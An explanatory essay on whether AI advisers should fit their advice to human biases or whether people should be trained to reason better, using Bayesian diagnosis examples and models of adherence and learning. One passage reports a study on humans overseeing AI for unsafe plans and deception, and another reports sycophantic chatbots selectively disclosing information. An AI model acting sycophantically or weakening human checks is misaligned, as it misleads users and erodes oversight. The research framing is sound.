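# Should AI compensate for the limits of human reasoning, or should people be trained to reason better?

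## Two ways to deal with errors in human reasoning

People make predictable mistakes when they judge risks, weigh evidence and choose between options. Psychologists have catalogued these mistakes since the 1970s, and there are two kinds of remedy. Fitting the advice means designing help around the way people decide, including their errors, without trying to change them. Training the person means improving someone's own reasoning through teaching, practice or feedback. The choice between them matters more in practice as AI advisers spread. These are algorithms that give a recommendation, prediction or answer to a person who makes the final decision. A doctor can now see the result of a calculation on a screen without knowing how to do it, and how much the doctor still needs to know is an open question.

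### A positive test result

Interpreting a medical test shows the difficulty. Suppose a disease affects 10 people in every 1,000. Of those 10, 8 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 103 people who test positive, 8 are ill, so someone with a positive result has about an 8% chance of being ill.

These are the numbers of the mammography problem, a standard exercise in research on judgement, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, adapted from earlier work by David Eddy. The usual wording has percentages in place of people. A woman of forty who attends routine screening has a 1% chance of breast cancer. If she has it, her mammogram will be positive with a probability of 80%; if she does not, with a probability of 9.6%. The answer then comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of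 new evidence:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

The top of the fraction is the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive. The bottom is that share plus the share who test positive without having cancer.

Few people reach the correct answer. Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine. On the breast-cancer problem, 69% of the physicians and 91% of the students answered incorrectly. Two mistakes are especially common. People confuse the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill, and they overlook how rare the disease is. Rarity greatly affects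 how often a positive result is correct. Hefter and colleagues cite an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, of a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of uninfected people. A positive result is correct 2% of the time when 5 in 10,000 people carry the virus, and 82% of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 do.

One remedy is to teach people the calculation. The usual lesson replaces the percentages with imagined people. Students start with 1,000 people, separate the 10 who are ill, work out how many in each group test positive, and divide the number of ill people who test positive by the total number of positives. Someone who has learned this can do the same for other tests with different numbers, without help.

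Another way is to let an AI adviser do the calculation and display 8% beside the test result. This takes no class time, but it works only if whoever set up the adviser entered the right prevalence and the doctor believes the figure. A doctor whose own estimate is 75% may average the two figures and end up a little above 40%, still about five times the correct figure. Advice fitted to the doctor would allow for this reaction, for instance by showing the figure before the doctor has formed an estimate or by briefly explaining why it is so low.

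An option between these two is to change the format, so that the laboratory prints the same facts as counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested this on 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with counts. The researchers accepted an answer only if the figure was right and the written working showed a valid method. Counts make the arithmetic easier because they already reflect how rare the disease is. The reader divides 8 by 8 + 95 and can ignore the base rate of 10 in 1,000. For physicians, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported a rise from 8% to 46% on the mammography problem.

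Those gains are at the high end. In a later meta-analysis of many experiments, an average of 4% of people answered correctly with percentages and 24% with counts. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) studied why three quarters of people still fail even with counts, and found that many of their participants had turned the counts back into percentages before calculating.

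The two remedies can also be combined. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, gave 577 medical students one question in percentages and one in counts, taught them for an hour, and then set the same two questions again. Before the class, 36% solved the question in percentages and 68% solved the one in counts. Afterwards, 64% and 89% did. Teaching alone and counts alone worked about equally well, and the two together worked better than either.

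### Bias and the standard behind it

A bias is a systematic departure of people's judgements from an agreed standard of good reasoning. Eddy's physicians showed a bias because nearly all of them erred in the same direction. If half had answered 2% and the other half 14%, they would have been inaccurate but right on average. Such scatter is a separate problem, and it can be just as large. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and the correct figure was about 5%.

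Calling something a bias also assumes a standard of good reasoning, and psychologists disagree about which standards apply. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, takes the example of a heart patient whose doctor can say either that 90% of patients are alive five years after an operation or that 10% are dead. The two statements are logically equivalent, so on one common standard a patient who reacts to them differently is making an error. Gigerenzer replies that the patient also needs to know how many survive without the operation, which neither statement gives, and that the speaker's choice of words is a clue. In one set of experiments, 80% to 94% of participants chose the "survival" wording to describe surgery when fewer patients survived without it. A listener who picks up on this is reasoning sensibly about the speaker. This defence works when the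 doctor chooses words candidly, but the same inference would mislead someone reading a brochure from a clinic that sells the operation.

Some rules of thumb work about as well as more complex methods. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) describes a set of at most four yes-or-no questions about a bank's accounts. The questions flagged 82% of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis and cleared 50% of those that survived, roughly matching a more complex statistical model. An adviser or teacher who corrected every shortcut like this would gain little for the effort and could do harm.

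The disagreement over the disease test is narrower, since everybody accepts 8% as the answer. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes two traditions. One attributes the wrong answers to limits in the mind, and the other to a mismatch between the mind and the way the experimenter presents the task. The paper's review complicates both explanations, because training and diagrams improve results even with percentages, and a minority of people solve the percentage version without help.

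### Nudges, boosts and what people carry over

A nudge steers behaviour by changing how choices are presented, and leaves the person's skill unchanged. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension plan that employees may leave. For the disease test, a hospital's ordering form could pre-select a repeat test instead of a biopsy after a first positive result. A boost strengthens a person's own ability to make decisions, for example by teaching a doctor to turn percentages into counts.

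Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) propose a practical way to tell nudges from boosts, which is to remove the intervention. If behaviour goes back to what it was, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. The printed counts are hard to classify by this test because they improve understanding, but only for the problem on the page. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff class them as a short-term boost that largely overlaps with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an educative nudge. Advocates of nudges and of boosts disagree about which approach governments should prefer, partly because they disagree about how much people can learn.

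Transfer is the use of a trained skill on problems or in settings that differ from those in the training. Feufel and colleagues' students practised on medical tests and were then examined on questions about choir members and poisonous mushrooms. That is transfer to a new subject, but the calculation was the same and the examination came right after the class.

Studies of training usually report an effect size (d or g), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Hefter and colleagues scored participants from −4 for confident wrong answers to +4 for confident right ones. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83. Dividing that 0.28-point gap by the standard deviation within the groups, about 1.25, gives a d of 0.22, a small difference that chance could easily produce. Specialists and senior physicians scored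 higher than doctors still in training by a d of 0.79, which counts as large. However, those two groups had only 19 and 11 people, so the plausible values run from 0.01 to 1.55.

### Following advice well

Reliance is how far a person follows an AI adviser. It differs from trust, which, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts it, involves a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A doctor may distrust the software and still act on its figure at the end of a long shift. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice. To measure either, an experimenter needs the person's answer from before the advice appeared. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes, shown here for the disease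 test:

| Doctor's first answer | Advice | Doctor switches | Doctor stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (75%) | Right (8%) | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right (8%) | Wrong (75%) | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep after wrong advice. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second, a difference that a simple count of agreements would hide. The table also shows why training affects how people use advice, since a doctor who cannot do the calculation has little basis for rejecting a wrong figure.

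Complementarity means that a person and an AI adviser do better together than either does alone. For example, a doctor might judge 70 cases in 100 correctly, the adviser 85, and the two together 90. If they reached only 80 together, the adviser would have helped the doctor, but the patients would have done better with the adviser alone. Complementarity requires each side to contribute something. In the disease test, the doctor might have felt a lump that the software has no record of. The 1% starting figure applies to women in routine screening. If 10% of women with such a lump have cancer, the same positive mammogram means a 48% chance of cancer, and a doctor who understands where the 8% comes from knows not to use it here.

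### What would count as an answer

The remedies can rank differently depending on whether one measures accuracy now or accuracy later, without help. Few are likely to improve immediate accuracy more than a correct figure on the screen, provided people follow it. But an adviser's 8% does not help a doctor when the system is down, and printed counts do not help when a patient brings in a leaflet full of percentages. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff make this point about public policy in general, noting that no government controls how every drug company, clinic and patient group presents its statistics. Training could help in those cases, but only if the skill lasts, and a test given right after a class cannot show whether it does.

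Changing the advice or its format usually takes less work than training people. A laboratory has to redesign its report only once. Feufel and colleagues designed their class for groups of up to 20, so teaching 577 students takes about thirty one-hour sessions, and the next intake will need more.

The two approaches also burden different people. Training takes up the learner's time, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills* warns that boosts could widen existing inequalities, because people from lower socio-economic backgrounds often have fewer resources for demanding programmes. It also warns policymakers against shifting responsibility from companies to individuals. With an AI adviser, the developer or the hospital pays, and the patient bears much of the harm from a wrong figure. Untrained doctors already harm patients too. *Natural frequency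 tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* notes that physicians who overestimate what a positive result means can cause distress and lead to unnecessary further care. In the worked case, 95 healthy people out of every 1,000 tested are at risk of this.

### What different studies can show

The studies on these questions differ in how well they can show cause and effect. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or a comparison group, so the groups differ at the start only by chance and a later difference between them is good evidence that the treatment caused it. The classroom study by Feufel and colleagues had no comparison group. All 577 students took the class before the second test, so the design cannot rule out that seeing the questions twice helped. A rise of 28 percentage points would be a large effect for repetition alone, but a control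 group would have shown how much repetition contributed. Comparing existing groups gives weaker evidence still. In the survey by Hefter and colleagues, senior physicians may have reasoned better because they had learned from experience, or because better reasoners were more likely to be promoted.

A weakness of many randomized trials is that participants often solve tidy problems on paper, with every number supplied and nothing at stake. In a field study, researchers observe real decisions in ordinary settings. For example, they might send the new report format to some clinics and count the biopsies that follow. If they choose the clinics at random, the field study is also a randomized trial. If clinics volunteer instead, they may already have been more careful than the others. Outcomes are also harder to score outside the laboratory, because it can take years to learn which patients were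 ill.

Studies of a system in use compare the records of a hospital or court that has already installed an AI adviser with its records from earlier years or with those of other institutions. They can reveal things that no trial on paper would, such as staff dismissing alerts under time pressure or patients who differ from those the developers had in mind. But it is hard to separate the adviser's effect from other changes in the same period. If the doctor sees the adviser's figure before thinking about the case, the records also lack the answer the doctor would have given alone, and a log of agreement doesn't show whether the doctor checked the figure or copied it.

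## The arguments for fitting advice to people and for training people

A hospital with a fixed budget can spend it on changing how an AI adviser presents its figures or on teaching doctors to interpret them. Researchers who build recommendation systems have made much of the argument for changing the advice. The argument for teaching comes mainly from the debate over nudges and boosts, where the examples are more often pensions and screening programmes than software.

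### The case for fitting the advice

The argument has five steps.

1. Advice affects an outcome only through what the person does with it.
2. People respond to advice with biases, and designers can predict many of them.
3. Training people out of their biases is slow and expensive, and the effect fades.
4. A change in design reaches every user at once.
5. Designers should therefore build advisers around the way people actually decide.

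*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) states the conclusion most explicitly. Most algorithms that recommend actions look for the plan that would be best if people followed it exactly, but people often don't. The paper cites a field experiment at a car parts seller, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on them.

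Their model uses a single number, the adherence level θ, for how often a person follows a recommendation. What happens in practice is then a mixture:

actual decisions = θ × recommended decisions + (1 − θ) × usual decisions

The best advice can depend on how often people follow it, as an invented example shows. Of every 100 patients who stay on drug A, 60 recover. If they stop A on Monday and start drug B on Tuesday, 80 recover, but if they stop A and never start B, only 10 do. Without advice, the doctor keeps patients on A and never prescribes B. If the doctor follows each recommendation half the time, 50 patients stay on A, 25 complete the switch and 25 end up with neither drug. Between 52 and 53 recover, fewer than the 60 who would have recovered without an adviser. The adviser should recommend the switch only if the doctor follows each step more than about 71% of the time, and should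 otherwise recommend staying on A.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from an algorithm's recommendations can produce results arbitrarily worse than existing practice, though they also give cases in which a person who follows the algorithm only some of the time does better than either would alone. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of staying silent, so that the adviser makes recommendations only at critical moments. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume a fixed level of adherence, but training might raise it. A designer who can also teach faces a trade-off between adapting advice to people and training them, and other researchers have modelled this trade-off mathematically.

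Many responses to advice are predictable on average. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgement and more readily accepted advice that matched their beliefs. People who overestimated their performance also relied too little on an accurate adviser. There are exceptions, such as clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it.

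People's opinions of advice can be a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Fitting the advice to those ratings would have pleased users more without changing donations.

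Daniel Kahneman, who began the research on biases with Amos Tversky, is the best-known sceptic about training. In a 2018 interview he accepted that long training might teach people to reason when something prompts them, but added: "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues." A question at the end of a class on Bayes' rule is plainly about Bayes' rule, but nothing tells a doctor reading a test result on a busy ward to use it.

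Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff trace the wider pessimism to a view of the mind as two systems, one fast and error-prone, the other slow and often too sluggish to correct it. Even experts in business, medicine and politics show the biases after years of chances to learn. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also quote Lawrence Phillips, who objected in 1983 that experimenters in this tradition almost never gave participants feedback or pointed out their inconsistencies, and so had studied little more than first impressions.

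Kahneman was less categorical in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, where he told the economist Tyler Cowen, "You can talk yourself out of some biases, I think." Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) dispute the stronger statement in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*. In their experiment, business students applied a lesson on bias to a case study without knowing that the researchers had connected the two.

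The remaining step, that a design change reaches everyone, holds only for people who use the product, and a design mistake reaches them just as quickly. The difference in cost is also smaller than it looks if the alternative is a short course. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite exercises that take a few minutes and training programmes that take a few hours, although somebody still has to organise them and people have to attend.

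### The best advice or the advice people will follow

Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked the public what an app should do when few people will follow the best advice. Each participant saw one of four situations: catching a flight, investing for retirement, training for a 5-kilometre run or living more healthily. One screen showed advice that was likely to work but that few people would follow, such as a long detour to the airport that avoids traffic. The other showed easier advice that more people would follow but that was unlikely to work. Some participants answered as the app's developer, some as its user, and some judged which screen was more ethical.

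Of the 817 people in the final analysis, 80.5% preferred to show the advice most likely to work. The share was 89.6% for the drive to the airport and about 74% for both the run and the healthier lifestyle. People in all three roles gave similar answers. Those who chose the effective advice often wrote that an app can control the quality of its advice and that users decide whether to follow it. Those who chose the easier advice wrote about helping more people make some progress. Nobody gave that reason for the airport drive, where a person either catches the flight or misses it.

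The choice in the study was easier than it looks, because participants could choose the effective advice without reducing the number of successes. In one version, the effective advice gave a 90% chance of success and 15% of users would follow it, while the easier advice gave a 15% chance and 90% would follow it. Anyone who followed neither had a 1% chance. Out of 1,000 users, about 144 would reach the goal with the effective advice and 136 with the easier advice. In the other version, with figures of 60% and 45%, the totals are again almost equal. If the easier advice had offered a 30% chance to the same 90% of users, it would have produced about 271 successes, and the study does not show how many participants would then have changed their minds.

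Dove and colleagues also excluded 772 of the 1,589 people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check or misunderstanding the probabilities. Those who remained were paid online workers in the United States, where, the researchers note, people value individual achievement highly. Still, most of these participants would want the doctor to see the better plan, which is a problem for a designer who wants to quietly recommend drug A because the doctor is unlikely to complete the switch to B. An adviser could satisfy them and still allow for the doctor's habits by recommending B if the doctor can start it the next day, and A otherwise.

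### The case for training people

The case for training also has five steps.

1. A skill stays with a person when the tool is absent.
2. It works in places where no designer has acted.
3. It protects people from designers whose interests differ from theirs.
4. Advisers make mistakes, and someone has to be able to notice.
5. People therefore need to reason well themselves, even where good advisers exist.

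Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff illustrate the first step with retirement savings. A scheme called Save More Tomorrow asks employees to commit now to higher contributions that start with future pay rises. It works because people mind future sacrifices less than present ones and few bother to leave a scheme once they are in it. Someone who moves to an employer without the scheme loses the benefit. A boost with the same aim would teach simple rules for saving and ways of imagining oneself in old age. When Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff wrote, no one had tested such a boost for pensions, but training of this type had worked for owners of very small businesses. Owners who learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers improved their financial practices more than owners who took a standard accounting course.

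The two researchers call it an empirical question whether a savings boost would raise contributions more than Save More Tomorrow, and they accept that a nudge repeated for years may create a habit that lasts after the nudge ends. So the first step supports training only for skills that last, and that support is weaker if the tool is almost always available.

The second and third steps concern settings that no government or hospital controls. Hertwig's *Boosting good decisions* describes competences as a counterweight to "commercial nudging", companies' use of the same techniques to sell things. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lateral reading, a method that professional fact-checkers use. The reader searches for what others say about the source of a doubtful web page instead of studying the page closely. People can do this even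 when the site's owner would prefer that they didn't.

Another of their examples fits the argument less well. An app called one sec makes users wait before it opens social media, and after six weeks it had cut their use of those apps by 57%. Hertwig and colleagues count it as a boost because people choose it and use it to control their own surroundings. But if the test is whether the effect lasts after the intervention is removed, the app may well be a nudge that people apply to themselves, since the result isn't evidence that they would scroll less after deleting it.

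Knowing about an adviser's slant can also protect people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants made smaller errors on objective questions after talking with a chatbot, even though it disclosed information selectively to agree with them. According to the paper's analysis, users who know roughly how sycophantic chatbots are can correct for the slant and still extract the useful information, but they correct too little if the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect. People can pick up this modest form of AI literacy by using chatbots, though they would have to update it as the products change.

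Competence also depends on circumstances. Hertwig and colleagues point out that understanding the value of ventilation does not help people in a building whose windows do not open. Similarly, a doctor who can recalculate the chance of cancer needs the test's error rates and a few minutes to use them. Training the doctor would achieve little without these, and providing them is a matter of design.

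### People as they are and people as they might be

In *The ethics of boost*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2025) describes the difference between the two remedies this way: "Nudge takes people as they are. Boost takes people as they might be." He accepts that boosting sounds more respectful but doubts that it is always better. His main example is breast-cancer screening. Of 200 women who attend, three die of breast cancer instead of four, and three others are treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Across Britain that comes to about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 needless treatments a year. A designer drew these facts as a simple diagram with counts in place of percentages, the format that advocates of boosting recommend. The National Health Service declined to publish it, and its own leaflet gives the main figures in words. Bovens suspects that the diagram would have discouraged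 some women from attending, and suggests that a health service might reasonably boost understanding a little less to save a few more lives.

In *A reply to Luc Bovens*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) answer the general remark by arguing that nudges accept human limitations and make use of them, while boosts "recognise human potential and seek to realise it". They cite research on skilled decisions in real settings as evidence that people can improve. On screening, they object that the diagram omits false positives and the harm these cause, and that women differ in how they weigh the harms against the benefit. They would not trust a medical industry with its own interests to make that trade-off for women.

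The objection about false positives is correct, but the conflict remains because a fuller diagram could discourage even more women. The two sides disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Better understanding can make things worse if the goal is fewer deaths from breast cancer, but it can hardly do so if the goal is a decision that each woman would stand by with the facts in front of her, even when she declines. The same question arises for an AI adviser that leaves out a figure because it tends to put people off treatment.

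Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between nudging and boosting matters morally. Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, call it "a distinction without a normative difference". Grüne-Yanoff (2018), in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, argues that both policies aim at what people themselves, on reflection, regard as good for them, but that they change behaviour in different ways and so have to meet different moral requirements.

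The main dispute is over autonomy, a person's control over their own choices. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that a boost needs the learner's cooperation and so cannot work in secret, while a default can work on people who never notice it. Bovens replies that people can autonomously authorise a nudge, for example by asking their spouse to plan healthier meals, choosing an employer with a healthy canteen, or electing a government that nudges them openly. He also thinks academics invented the labels largely for marketing and that each policy should be judged on its details.

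Bovens's reply works for advice when the person knows about the arrangement, as when doctors authorise it by asking for an adviser that takes their habits into account. But a doctor who is told "stay on drug A" has not authorised the arrangement if they don't know that the adviser withheld a better plan because it predicted incomplete follow-through. Patients, who bear the consequences, have usually had no say either.

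### Who gains and who pays

The Max Planck Institute worries that boosts could widen inequalities. This concern is strongest for voluntary courses, because the people who sign up may be those who need them least. Defaults require no action, so automatic enrolment in a pension reaches even employees who never open the letter about it.

Training can also narrow gaps between children. Hertwig and colleagues cite an app that gives parents bedtime stories with maths problems in them. Children whose parents were anxious about maths normally lag behind their classmates, but with the app they caught up. The parents needed little time and no confidence in maths. Advice that ignores people's limits can be unfair too. In the study by Dove and colleagues, the effective advice helped only the users who could stick to it, and some participants defended it because they thought those users deserved the reward.

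Bovens raises the broader worry that a focus on individual skill diverts attention from poverty and injustice. Longer family meals may improve children's diets, but some poor neighbourhoods have no shops that sell fresh food, and playful maths at home does not make up for unequal school funding. He draws on the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that politicians and companies like policies aimed at individuals because these reduce the pressure for laws and taxes. This objection applies to nudges as much as to boosts. Hertwig and colleagues reply that boosting is one tool among several and no substitute for seat-belt laws or tobacco taxes. But Chater and Loewenstein's claim is about what politicians do when a cheaper policy is available, and Hertwig and colleagues offer no evidence on that. Training could reduce the pressure for other fixes in hospitals too,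 since a manager who has sent every doctor on a course in handling AI advice may feel less need to replace a faulty AI adviser.

### Copying people's mistakes

Fitting advice to the way people decide could entrench their errors. The risk depends on how the designer uses information about behaviour. In 2023 Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argued in *Human bias in algorithm design* that many algorithms treat whatever people choose as what they want. Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its own past decisions, and the algorithm reproduced a gender bias that nobody had noticed in the individual decisions. Netflix users fill their watch lists with serious films and then stream the lighter ones that the service recommends. An algorithm that observes employees saving a lot under one pension form and little under another will infer that the two groups want different things, when the difference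 comes from the form.

Morewedge and colleagues still want designers to build algorithms around real human psychology, because designers who assume users are rational copy biases that they could correct for if they understood them. To tell biases from real preferences, they recommend comparing what people do with what they say they want (though people often cannot explain their preferences), observing choices over a longer period, and running experiments. In one experiment, researchers paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The users spent 22% less time on it afterwards and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. A designer could also train an algorithm on people who decide well, such as safer drivers.

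In the disease test, an adviser that learned to display 75% because doctors accept that figure would be copying their error. One that displays 8% with a short explanation, because doctors tend to reject 8% on its own, allows for the error and still gives the right answer. A company that measures success by how often users agree has an incentive to move towards the first kind of adviser.

People sometimes like advice they disagree with. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants read advice on dilemmas and favoured an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values suggested. The experiment measured which adviser people chose, not whether anyone reconsidered. It suggests that designers can fit an adviser's reasoning to a person without also fitting its conclusion.

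### When the adviser reasons better than the person checking it

AI systems now reason better than most people on many tasks, but hospitals, courts and AI companies still expect people to check their answers. Checking becomes harder to do well as the AI improves. Suppose a checker corrects 40% of an AI's wrong answers and mistakenly changes 4% of its right ones. The table shows the effect on 1,000 cases.

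| | Adviser right 700 times | Adviser right 950 times |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the checker fixes | 120 | 20 |
| Right answers the checker spoils | 28 | 38 |
| Right answers after checking | 792 | 932 |

The same checker improves the weaker adviser by 92 cases and makes the stronger one worse by 18. The checker would have to spoil fewer than about 2% of the stronger adviser's right answers to improve its results. The consequences of each case also matter, since 20 prevented deaths would outweigh 38 unnecessary repeat tests. But teaching people to reason better in general, and then to trust their own answers, could lower accuracy if the adviser is still better than they are. The case for training is stronger when people learn the adviser's particular weaknesses, such as having no record of a patient's lump.

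People catch some errors that AI makes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model has been deceptive. They chose tasks on which models score below 70%, so their comparison is weak evidence about tasks that AI has mastered. Groups of three people, working alone, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. Anyone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

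The researchers then gave people help from the AI. One method fitted the advice to a known bias, people's tendency to defer to the answer at the top of a list, by showing three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence. The groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it had answered correctly. A second method, which used Google's Gemini to divide each task into parts, had a similar effect. People recognised the danger in detailed but unsafe plans 89.7% of the time without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two methods. The comparison between conditions was not a controlled experiment, so the help may not explain all of the drop.

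Advice can therefore make a person more accurate but less useful as a check. *Position* (2026) argues for AI that mirrors human reasoning. Some of its survey respondents wanted such reasoning for decisions where someone is accountable, and one explained that doctors could then discuss it with patients. Familiar reasoning is easier to follow, but the reasons shown in Shi and colleagues' first method did not help people reject wrong answers.

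One alternative is to collect the person's judgement before showing the AI's answer and then combine the two. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between the two answers based on how confident the person and the AI were. Across 260 combinations of task and method, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the AI, because the confidence scores did not reliably identify the AI's mistakes. The study did not try training raters to recognise those mistakes. Such training would also face the difficulty that using the AI daily may erode the skill needed to check it.

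## A model of when an adviser should adapt and when it should teach

An adviser can train people without giving them a lesson, because people learn from the facts they use. A doctor who keeps ordering a new blood test gradually learns how much the result matters, but will misread some results in the meantime. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model the choice this creates for the designer of an advising algorithm. The algorithm can fit its advice to the doctor by picking facts the doctor already interprets well, or train the doctor by picking more informative facts that the doctor will misread at first. In one of their examples, it chooses between a throat culture that the doctor knows well and a newer, more precise blood test that the doctor cannot yet interpret.

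### How the model works

The doctor estimates something, such as a patient's risk of a bacterial infection, from test results. Each test has a true weight, a, which is how much the risk rises when the result is one standard deviation above average. The doctor has a belief, h, about each weight, and the belief may be wrong. For each patient the algorithm selects the tests, up to some limit on their number, and the doctor adds up the results:

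prediction = doctor's estimate of the average risk + sum of (h × result) over the selected tests

The doctor assumes that any other test would have come out average, so it adds nothing to the prediction. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, averaged over patients. If the doctor is right about the average risk and the results of different tests are unrelated, this loss splits into one part for each test. A test the doctor doesn't use adds a², the error from missing its information. A test the doctor uses adds (a − h)², the error from misreading it. For a test with a positive weight, using it helps only if h lies between 0 and 2a, so a doctor who gives a test more than twice its proper weight predicts better without it.

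The doctor's belief about a test moves towards the true weight with each use and otherwise stays where it is. The algorithm picks tests to minimise the total error over all future patients, and each later patient counts for less:

total error = error for patient 1 + δ × error for patient 2 + δ² × error for patient 3 + …

Whoever runs the adviser chooses the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means later patients count almost as much as the present one. δ can also stand for the chance that another patient will follow this one.

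### One doctor and three tests

In Noti and colleagues' main example, the doctor gives test 2 the right weight, test 3 slightly too much and test 1 far too much.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's belief | Error added without the test | Error added on first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the best choice is tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. With all three tests, the error is 0.25 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.2525, which is worse than the doctor's error of 0.14 with no tests. Test 1 carries the most information, but this doctor overreacts to it so strongly that including it increases the error.

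Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm always selects all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for each later one. If it always selects tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns test 1's true weight. After two patients, the total error is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.1825 with tests 2 and 3. After three patients, the totals are 0.2525 and 0.2725, so selecting all three gives the lower total from the third patient on.

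That comparison counts every patient equally. With a discount factor, including test 1 costs an extra 0.16 on the first patient and saves 0.09 on each later one, so the two plans break even when

0.16 = 0.09 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.09 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which gives δ = 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64. If δ is the chance of another patient, 0.64 corresponds to an average of about 2.8 patients. A hospital should therefore spare a locum who will see two patients from test 1, and show it to anyone who is staying.

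### Patience and speed of learning

Noti and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal plan that keeps the same set of tests throughout, so there is no need to start with familiar tests and bring in the difficult one later. In the example, introducing test 1 at the tenth patient brings the same initial loss and the same later gains as introducing it at the first, only discounted more heavily. If the gains outweigh the loss, the doctor should start at once, and if they don't, waiting will not change that. The algorithm can find the best set by scoring each test separately and choosing those with the highest positive scores, up to the limit.

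As δ rises, the best set becomes more informative, and above some value of δ it is the most informative set within the limit. The best set for a fast learner is also at least as informative as the best set for a slow learner.

If the doctor learns slowly, with each use removing only a tenth of the remaining misjudgement, the break-even δ in the example rises from 0.64 to 0.90, which corresponds to about ten patients on average. The doctor would predict better without test 1 for the first five patients.

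Teaching can also remove the conflict. Suppose a short lesson lowers the doctor's belief about test 1 from 0.8 to 0.5, which is still too high. The error with all three tests is then 0.0425 for the first patient, less than half the 0.0925 of the plan without test 1. The lesson lets the doctor use the better advice immediately, so the two remedies work together here.

### When the algorithm misjudges the doctor

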